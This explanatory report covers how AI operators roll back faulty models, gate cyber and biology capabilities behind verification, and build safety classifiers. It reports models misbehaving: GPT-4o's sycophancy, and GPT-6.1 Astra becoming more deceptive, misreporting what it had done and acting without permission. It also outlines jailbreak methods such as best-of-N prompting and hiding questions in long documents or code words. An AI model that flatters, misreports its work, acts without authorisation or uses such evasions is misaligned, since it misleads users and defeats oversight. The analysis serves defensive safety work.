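Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three of them said that before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

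OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and it said this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began the full rollback, which was slower.

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block a launch over faults such as deception or unreliability, even if trial users liked the model, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. It planned an extra trial phase for volunteers in some cases.

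In September 2026 OpenAI applied a similar standard to GPT-6.1 Astra and withheld the model, which it had planned to release in October (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to act without authorisation. It did not always tell users honestly what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI caught these faults before release, so it had no deployed version of the model to roll back.

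### Good changes lost with the bad

According to the release notes, the April update also changed the timing of GPT-4o's memory saving and improved its problem-solving in science and mathematics. Returning to the earlier version removed those changes as well as the flattery.

The same problem limited how far back OpenAI was willing to go. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. An older version might have been less sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to lose the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the sycophancy but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of it by default.

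A rollback can also remove safety fixes. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the update with the previous GPT-5 on automated tests, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations:

| Subject of the conversations | Acceptable answers, previous GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, updated GPT-5 |
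|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% |

If OpenAI had later found a cybersecurity flaw in the updated model and gone back one version, it would have lost all of these gains. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the old version would have failed much less often in ordinary use than in the table. But the people affected would have been among the most vulnerable users.

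An operator can reduce this loss by keeping some safeguards outside the weights. A classifier that reads requests can usually stay in place when the model behind it changes. A rollback removes any fix trained into the newer weights, so the operator has to train it into the old version again. Smaller updates also help, since each rollback then removes less. If OpenAI had released its April changes one at a time, it might have been able to withdraw only the one whose addition caused the problem.

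### What remains after a rollback

Like a shutdown, a rollback does not reverse what an agent has already done. If an agent has deleted files or sent emails, someone has to repair the damage separately. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) mentions that OpenAI disclosed cases of its agents accessing US and Australian government websites in ways the company had not intended. Restoring an older model would not undo that access.

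Stored text can carry a fault into the restored version. ChatGPT keeps memories about its users, and the restored model reads those the faulty one saved. It also reads the faulty model's replies when a user continues an old conversation. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but neither of its accounts mentions removing memories saved while the update was live. An agent such as Astra can keep notes on a long programming task, so a mistaken or harmful plan could outlast the version that wrote it. A thorough rollback would mark or delete what the faulty version had stored, though this would lose some useful notes.

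A model's outputs can also end up in other models' training data. OpenAI trains its models partly on ideal responses written by existing models. Outsiders also train on model outputs through distillation, which WinBuzzer (2026) describes as using a large model's outputs to train a smaller or competing one. An operator can remove a withdrawn version's outputs from its own future training data if it has recorded where they came from, but it cannot remove them from a competitor's.

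Finally, a rollback does not remove a danger that the earlier version shares. For example, going back from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 would not have stopped an attacker from finding the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, because the older model could find them too. The GPT-4o rollback had a similar limit. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was a problem across the industry, and that fully addressing it would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

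### Retiring old models while keeping one in reserve

Operators retire old models because every extra version takes up servers and staff time. Older models can also be less safe. OpenAI reports that clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations found 39–52% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

Many users nevertheless wanted GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users lost a model that some were attached to and others relied on for work. Information Age reported that Altman called the sudden removal of models from users' workflows a mistake. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 (Thurrott, *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*, 2026), with about two weeks' notice. It gave 30 days' notice for the later retirement of GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for that of o3.

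An operator can keep a retired version in reserve without offering it to anyone, which stops attackers from choosing the version with the weakest safeguards. But a stored version gradually becomes harder to use, because the apps, tools and classifiers around it change and attackers discover jailbreaks that nobody has tried on it. To keep a rollback possible, the operator has to retest the reserve version regularly and be able to free enough servers to run it.

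O'Brien and colleagues suggest deciding in advance who would move to the reserve version. In their example, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The operator keeps the current model running for an approved list of safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. O'Brien and colleagues also want contracts for critical services to require a backup, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

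### Customers who fix their software to one version

Businesses that build on a model can choose how closely to follow its updates. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) distinguishes aliases from pinned versions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The operator can point an alias at a newer version, while a pinned name always refers to the same one. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update to developers under the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest", and planned to bring the improvements to a dated version some weeks later.

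A customer using an alias gets both a faulty update and its rollback automatically. A customer who pins a version avoids the faulty update but also misses later safety fixes in the weights. Pinning is most awkward when the pinned version is itself dangerous. The operator can then return an error, as in a shutdown, or redirect requests to another version, which keeps the customer's product running but changes its behaviour in ways the customer has not tested. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that operators establish the right to make such corrections in their contracts before they need it.

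Even a pinned version can start to behave differently, because its name fixes the weights but not the software that runs them. In August 2025, an upgrade to Anthropic's serving software made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025). Pinning could not have protected customers from this fault. When Anthropic rolled the software back, customers benefited without changing their code.

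Customers need to know when such changes happen, since their own products may start to behave differently. One interviewee told LeadDev that providers should state what changed, when, who was affected and what they are doing to prevent a repeat.

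## Can a capability be reserved for some users?

A shutdown or rollback affects every user, including the great majority who never tried anything dangerous. An operator that knows enough about its users can instead keep a capability available to some and withhold it from the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this for cybersecurity, because penetration testers, who are paid to break into a client's systems and report the weaknesses, need much the same help from a model as criminals do. Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now calls Daybreak.

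### From application to revocation

The operator first checks who is applying. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals show a physical government photo ID, not a photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number.

Purpose is harder to establish than identity. Applicants describe their work, and a company's internal testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic can check that a company exists and that its testers hold certificates, but not what they will do later. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the information it collects will not prevent all misuse.

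The operator then assigns a tier, which determines how far the operator loosens the safeguards. An organisation that asks Anthropic for a high tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues.

The system has to apply the tier to every request, so it looks up the user's role or the project the request came from. After OpenAI approves access, an administrator still has to enable the looser safeguards for particular users or projects, and in the current programming interface and apps the user also has to select them for the request. They are off by default, which keeps them out of work that doesn't need them, such as a company's customer-service chatbot. Anthropic similarly advises customers to keep each tier in its own workspace, and it caps the number of people in the higher tiers. If a customer using its developer console exceeds the cap, all of that customer's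 workspaces lose the special access until the number falls back within the cap.

Approved users are still monitored. Anthropic's programme requires by default that people can review what its automated systems flag. It also bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

When an operator finds abuse, it can suspend the account or only withdraw access to the reserved tier. Withdrawing access is the finer measure because the user keeps the ordinary service. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that members who don't meet OpenAI's login requirements return to the standard level of access. Suspension makes more sense for a plainly malicious user, who could do harm with the ordinary service too.

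Appeals are the least developed step. Anthropic lets a refused applicant apply again after seven days. OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt at verification, but its support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. Secrecy makes the checks harder to game, but an honest applicant can't tell what went wrong. After OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, it removed Daybreak access from the affected individuals, who had to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back.

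### What each signal can establish

An operator pieces a user's identity together from several signals, each of which establishes less than it may seem to.

| Signal | What it can establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Someone who controls a card agreed to pay, and a bank in a certain country issued it | Stolen cards; a reseller who pays on behalf of many hidden users |
| Location | Roughly where the connection enters the internet | Relay services that make a user appear to be elsewhere |
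| Age | A date of birth, from an ID document, or a likely age, from behaviour | A minor using an adult's account |
| Nationality | One citizenship, from a passport | Dual nationals choose which passport to show; many driving licences show no citizenship |
| Employer | A link to a registered organisation, from a company email address and business records | Shell companies, stolen mailboxes, former staff whose accounts still work |

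Anthropic accepts a driver's licence as well as a passport, so it may not know a verified person's nationality. It checks the organisation and the person applying, and the customer's own administrator then adds colleagues. So the programme by itself would not have let Anthropic apply the June order only to foreign nationals.

In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that wanted to use its latest models through its API, and it met a similar criticism. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected the check to keep out developers from certain countries and tie each developer to one organisation. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) pointed out that verifying an organisation does not verify each of its users.

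People can get around the check by sharing an account, because the person typing need not be the person who passed it. Stronger logins make this harder. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to register a physical security key, which holds a login credential that nobody can copy to another device, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. Software usually identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that anyone can copy. Anthropic makes customers in its lowest tier replace these keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier from 15 December 2026.

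Resellers create the same gap on a larger scale, since one approved customer could pass on requests for hundreds of strangers. OpenAI prohibits reselling Daybreak or using it in products for outside customers, and directs those customers to a separate partner programme. Anthropic lets an approved security firm serve clients if the firm's staff operate the model and the clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

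Document checks and selfies make it harder to fake an identity, but they can't detect a real person with a real job who intends to misuse the access. To catch that person, the operator has to rely on watching what they do.

### One Claude model under two names

Anthropic has used this kind of gating to sell each of its strongest models in two versions, which share the same weights but have different safeguards. The first pair was Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, followed by Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

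Because the weights are identical, the gap between the two scores shows roughly how much the safeguards reduce performance on a given kind of work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research tasks. On a programming test described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the earlier pair scored 55.8% and 60.9%. These averages don't show how much the effect varies between users. Most lose nothing, but a specialist whose tasks all fall in a blocked area loses most of the strong model's advantage.

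Anthropic offers specialists two programmes, each of which lifts only the restriction that gets in the way of their work. The Cyber Verification Program changes the cyber safeguards and leaves the biology safeguards in place. The Life Sciences Verification Program does the reverse. Someone who stole a penetration tester's account would therefore get no extra help designing a biological virus.

Until October 2026 the cyber programme had a single level of access, which covered Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. It now has three:

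| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
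| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government | 25 | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and higher tiers have looser safeguards. An independent researcher can therefore use Mythos for defensive work, which was impossible in June. Anthropic warns approved users that the safeguards will still block some permitted work by mistake.

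The life sciences programme is newer. In August Anthropic had enrolled only its first participants, in partnership with the US government, but by November researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a comparable scheme at OpenAI. The company considers an applicant's biosafety measures, security and intended use, then allows more detailed answers on dual-use topics while still blocking anything to do with weapons. Applicants request a form from their OpenAI account representative, which is easier for a drug company that is already a customer than for a small university laboratory.

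### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers. Blue covers defensive tasks such as malware analysis and checking patches, and Red covers advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research. These resemble Anthropic's two lower tiers, but OpenAI varies both the models and the safeguards by tier, while Anthropic varies the safeguards but not the models.

OpenAI requires an organisation to prove more before it loosens the safeguards on stronger models. A Blue user, for instance, gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but needs Red approval to get reduced safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Red organisations can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval beyond Red, and customers who use it through the API must send their requests from network addresses they have registered in advance.

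Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme.

### Giving defenders a head start

These programmes practise differential access, which means deliberately giving defenders better AI capabilities than attackers have, or giving them the same capabilities sooner. The argument is that if defenders have a strong flaw-finding model for some months before attackers get an equal one, they can remove many of the flaws that attackers would have used. Finding a software flaw is equally useful to both sides at first, but attackers gain nothing by finding it once the software's maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix.

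Withholding the model from everyone would waste those months. Attackers may eventually get a similar capability by using an open-weight model, stealing weights or building their own model, and they would then face defenders who had never used one. The argument for reserving a capability does not apply to skills that attackers can already get elsewhere, because restricting those mainly hinders defenders who don't qualify for access.

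Anthropic's releases roughly follow this plan. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders and maintainers of critical software. In September it began letting all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them. The selected group therefore had about five months to find flaws with a Mythos-class model before the public could. The benefit depends on how fast they worked and how fast others installed their fixes, since a factory or hospital may run unpatched software for years. Their lead was smaller for simple flaws like those in Amazon's report, because weaker models could find them too.

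Critics object that vetting favours large organisations. A big company can support its application for Red Team Access with its annual report, a security certificate or a year-old bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic has a route for small testing firms without accreditation, which requires a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates and a sample of recent work. But these firms also need background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins, which cost a small firm proportionally more.

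Favouring large organisations can be justified when their work protects others. Reviewing each applicant takes staff time, and a fix to a widely used program protects millions of people who never applied for access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* gives priority to infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. But a fix to common software doesn't help a clinic that has misconfigured its own server. The clinic needs either access through the lowest tier, which is relatively easy to get, or a vetted security firm to do the work.

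Favouring one country's organisations is harder to justify on security grounds. Before the June order, Anthropic had been extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, and Anthropic was negotiating with the US government over wider access. The cyber programme's current requirements include no such limit, but the government still helps to review applications for the highest tier. Companies in Europe and Asia run much of the same software as American ones, so delaying their access leaves flaws unfixed that could affect everyone. A government that fears foreign intelligence services may accept that risk, but nationality is a poor guide to whether a security team is honest.

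Independent researchers have the strongest complaint. Both companies now admit them to the defensive tier, which covers much of their work, but generally keep them out of the tier for writing exploits. Researchers often need a working exploit to convince a company that a flaw is serious. Anthropic also lets a security firm support its Red Team application with a single recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue, while an individual with dozens of such credits cannot apply. One reason for caution is that a lone researcher has no employer to supervise the work or answer for misuse. But a long public record of reporting flaws responsibly is arguably better evidence of good intent than a business registration, and Anthropic could accept that record while monitoring these researchers more closely or limiting their usage.

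### Why enforcement needs records

Vetting can only assess what a user has done in the past, and classifiers usually judge one exchange at a time, so some attacks escape both. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Stolen credentials can be just as hard to spot, because the thief passes every identity check and often only a change in the account's normal behaviour reveals the theft. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers.

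The operator has to store requests to compare them over time. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required all prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models, which include Fable, to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them. This affected businesses with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the operator discards prompts and outputs. It changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

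Anthropic said that it would not train models on the records, that only a small set of approved reviewers could read them, normally after an automated flag, and that each access would be recorded in a log the reviewers could not alter. It would delete the records after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything the law required it to keep. An attacker could therefore spread a project over several months, and unless something triggered a flag, the records of the early steps would be deleted before the later ones looked suspicious.

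According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms were unable to adopt the models because the data retention requirement conflicted with privacy rules. Customers told Anthropic that letting another company hold their data meant notifying all their own clients and rewriting contracts. Some also worked with privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, which only certain staff may read. The requirement was meant to make fine restrictions possible, but these customers could not use the models at all, as if the restriction had been a coarse one.

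In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers can keep prompts and answers in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any flags to the customer's staff, so no one at Anthropic has to read the traffic. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* noted that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

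The arrangement moves work as well as data to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that a regulated firm now has to staff the queue of alerts itself. This should work well against a thief using an employee's login, because the firm is eager to catch the thief. It offers less protection if the firm is a front for the attacker, or if the person misusing the model also controls the alerts. Anthropic therefore has to be more careful about which organisations it admits.

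Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was still not generally available when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use its strongest models with no data retention. These customers include some members of the Cyber Verification Program, which in April excluded customers without retention, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. As a result, Anthropic has no stored records from some of the organisations with the loosest cyber safeguards, so it can't search those records for slow or scattered misuse. These organisations are probably among Anthropic's most trustworthy customers, but their credentials are also especially worth stealing.

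### Thousands of accounts with one owner

All these measures depend on each account representing one person or organisation. This can fail when outsiders distil a model, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic reports that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, and warns that they can then release the copied capabilities without adequate safeguards.

Operators usually defend against heavy use by suspending accounts and by limiting how many requests each account can make, which is called a rate limit. Suppose a distiller wants 10 million answers in 30 days and the operator allows each account 1,000 requests a day. One account could collect only 30,000 answers. With 5,000 accounts, each needs to send just 67 requests a day, which looks like a programmer's normal use. If the operator finds and bans 500 of them, the rest can make up the difference by sending about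 74 a day each. Lowering the limit to 50 would hold 5,000 accounts to three quarters of the target, but it would also cut off many legitimate users.

Bans work better when the operator can remove a whole network of accounts at once. Accounts with one owner may share a payment method, a block of network addresses or a style of prompt, but the operator can find these links only by comparing records across accounts. Identity checks also help by making each replacement account more expensive, since a fake identity with a passport and a matching face costs a good deal more than a fake email address. But checking everyone would put off many honest users, so operators mostly reserve strict checks for their most dangerous capabilities. Distillers can still learn a lot from the ordinary service without passing those checks.

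Anthropic has therefore also restricted the technique, whoever uses it. A classifier diverts suspected distillation requests to a weaker model. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from rewriting earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the transcript of Claude's thinking, a known way to extract that thinking, so creating more fake accounts no longer gave access to this method. Existing accounts kept the feature at first, to avoid breaking customers' software, but Anthropic planned to remove it for everyone with later models.

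## Can one kind of request be blocked while the rest keeps working?

Trusted access programmes cover only people who apply. Everyone else uses the ordinary service, where the operator knows little about them and has to rely on what they ask. The operator can train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a safety classifier alongside the model to catch them.

### Refusals trained into the model

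Developers teach a model to refuse by having it answer many harmful and harmless requests, scoring the answers, and adjusting the weights so that it tends to decline the harmful requests and help with the rest. The model can then refuse without a separate system. Its refusals can also be quite selective. In the same reply, a model can explain how a poison affects the body and decline to explain how to make it.

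Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 measures how well this works with the classifiers off. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, the model declined or safely redirected 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. With the Claude app's system prompt, it handled 99.53% of the harmful requests safely but refused 0.34% of the benign ones. Many of the failures were partial. In one case the model declined to give a dose for injecting a drug, then explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades such answers strictly, though a drugs charity might give similar advice.

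Those requests were plain ones. Trained refusal holds up much less well when people try to defeat it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested several set-ups on a sample of prompts from people hunting for jailbreaks. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and a model trained to refuse gave harmful answers to about 14%. Adding a classifier that checked the prompts cut this to 2%, and a further classifier on the answers cut it to 0.5%. (Even the untrained model's rate was low, probably because many attackers had reworded their questions until little of the original harm was left.)

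Sharma and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a model to resist attacks that had succeeded. In their early experiments, the resistance often failed to carry over, for example from ordinary text to computer code. Retraining the main model is also slow and may change its other behaviour. An operator can instead retrain a classifier and swap it in without changing the main model's weights.

### From written rules to a threshold

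Anthropic's method starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and allow. The one for chemical weapons prohibits help with purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production, and allows lists of common medications and explanations of school chemistry. The allowed categories are essential because the classifier learns from them that most questions about chemicals are fine.

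A language model without refusal training then writes example requests and answers for every rule. Software paraphrases these examples, translates them and wraps them in known jailbreaks so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in different forms. The researchers add harmless text and fine-tune a language model on the whole collection.

The resulting classifier gives each text a score, which is roughly the estimated probability that the text is harmful. The classifier that checks answers updates its score after every token (a word or piece of a word), so the system can stop an answer partway through.

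The operator chooses a threshold, and the system either refuses requests that score above it or sends them to a weaker model. Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept those that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most 0.5% more false positives on multi-turn conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs.

### The prototype of 2025 and its successor

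Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, but none of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten answers, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic in the Claude app, far too much for a real product.

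A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content, and covered only chemical weapons. It refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts. The model's refusal training alone blocked 14%.

These results come from two systems. The prototype withstood 3,000 hours of attack by humans. The cheaper version refused only 0.38% of conversations, but it faced only automated attacks. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, false positives came to about 1.74%.

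Both versions checked the request and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found this to be a weakness. An attacker could scatter a question through a long harmless document, or have the model answer in code words that looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the answer. Such attacks do make the model less useful. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks of this kind. To fix the weakness, the researchers used an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

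The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the older design. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a probe in front of it, which uses very little computing to check numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the two scores together decide whether to block. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one only triggers a check by the full classifier.

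| System | Computing overhead, with the older design as 100% | Serious vulnerabilities found per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The newer design clearly uses much less computing power. Its drop in refusals is less impressive than a comparison with the 2025 figure of 0.38% suggests, because the researchers' rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

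The gain in robustness is harder to judge. Testers attacked the final system for about 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and no universal jailbreak. But if the final system had serious vulnerabilities at the same rate as the older design, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none in that many attempts. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small classifier in front, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

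### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate ones. Each day it catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests but also flags about 50,000 legitimate ones, so only about one flag in 530 is correct. When harmful requests are very rare, even a small error rate on legitimate ones produces far more false alarms than correct flags, which is known as the base-rate problem. At a minute per flag, checking them all by hand would take more than 100 people working eight-hour days, so the system has to act on most flags automatically.

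Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two use invented but plausible rates for the same classifier:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.05% | 80 | 5,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.5% | 95 | 50,000 |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 99 | 500,000 |

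Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 3,000 false positives for each additional harmful request caught. Lowering it from middle to low adds more than 110,000 for each. An operator might accept that many false positives to stop someone making a pathogen, but would be unlikely to accept them to stop a phishing email.

A better classifier, by contrast, can reduce false positives without missing more harmful requests. If retraining cut the false-positive rate to 0.05% and kept detection at 95%, the service would flag 45,000 fewer legitimate requests a day and catch the same 95 harmful ones.

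The false positives are also spread unevenly across topics. If biology made up 2% of the traffic in the example and attracted all the false positives, the classifier would flag a quarter of legitimate biology requests, while the average across the service stayed at 0.5%. Sharma and colleagues saw a milder form of this pattern, with false positives rising more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

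### Fallback to a weaker model

A false positive does less damage if the user still gets an answer, so Fable's fallback passes blocked requests to an Opus model. The Claude app tells the user when this happens. Anthropic advises businesses that use Fable through the programming interface to set up the fallback themselves. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5.

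Falling back to a weaker model limits an attacker to what that model can do. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because its classifiers so reliably diverted those tasks to the weaker model. Attackers and legitimate security researchers therefore both gained little over a model that was already on sale.

Independent tests give some idea of the collateral loss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the Agents' Last Exam tasks it handled itself, but only 17.6% of those where its safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards affected about 15% of the tasks. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The much older Opus 4 scored 74.2%, so the lower figure probably comes from marking blocked questions wrong rather than scoring the fallback model's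 answers.

Telling users about a fallback also shows attackers which requests trigger it, so they can look for wording that narrowly avoids it. Anthropic said it initially hid its restrictions on AI development for this reason, but called that choice a mistake in the same statement, which Willison quotes.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets Fable's classifiers to block some requests that it believes are harmless. In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories it uses for cybersecurity:

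- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station, offers attackers far more than it offers defenders. The classifiers are meant to block all of it.
- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing and writing exploits. Security professionals do this work every day, but Fable blocks it because Anthropic cannot tell them from criminals.
- Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
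- Benign use includes debugging, installing patches and analysing logs. Anthropic does not intend to block it, though some blocks happen anyway.

The low-risk and benign requests that the classifiers block make up the safety margin. Suppose a plainly harmful request normally scores 0.9, and a jailbreak disguises it, lowering its score to 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 would let the disguised request through. A threshold of 0.5 would still block it, along with every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.7. With a wide margin, a jailbreak that lowers scores only slightly lets through only requests that were never very dangerous.

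Anthropic put the jailbreak that Amazon reported in June into this group, saying that it exposed only routine defensive work. That is debatable, because the demonstration included exploit code, and Anthropic's categories list exploit development as high-risk. Anthropic can reply that weaker models wrote the same code. Its categories already make a similar allowance for finding a flaw, which counts as low-risk if other widely available models can find the same flaw and high-risk otherwise. The same request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk as rival models improve, so Anthropic has to keep updating what it counts as high-risk.

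### Fable's safeguards from June to November 2026

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct fallbacks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false-positive rate (The Hacker News, 2026). It is also an average over all users. Biologists encountered fallback far more often, because Fable sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

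Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that Fable's safeguards also rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics, longform.social reported. Anthropic's July categories list incident response as benign.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It widened the block partly because the new model beat specialised protein models at a step in designing gene therapies, which use harmless viruses to carry genes into cells. The model had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and it had not been trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

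The classifier that Anthropic trained during the June suspension blocked the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false positives the classifier caused in coding and debugging.

The August update to the biology classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable could now answer questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework, and Anthropic found that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Part of the improvement came from the classifier getting better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. But the launch version had blocked almost all biology on purpose, so part of it also came from Anthropic choosing to allow requests it had previously meant to block.

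Cyber interventions fell sharply again with Fable 5.1, released in September. Kelly, in *Claude Fable 5.1*, cites Anthropic's figure of about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Two changes contributed to the drop, and the figure combines their effects.

One reason blocks fell is that Anthropic decided to permit more. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for flaws in source code, which is what programmers write, but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Access to source code is only a rough guide to a user's intent, and a poor one for open-source software, whose code anyone can download. This decision would have reduced blocks even if the classifier had become no more accurate.

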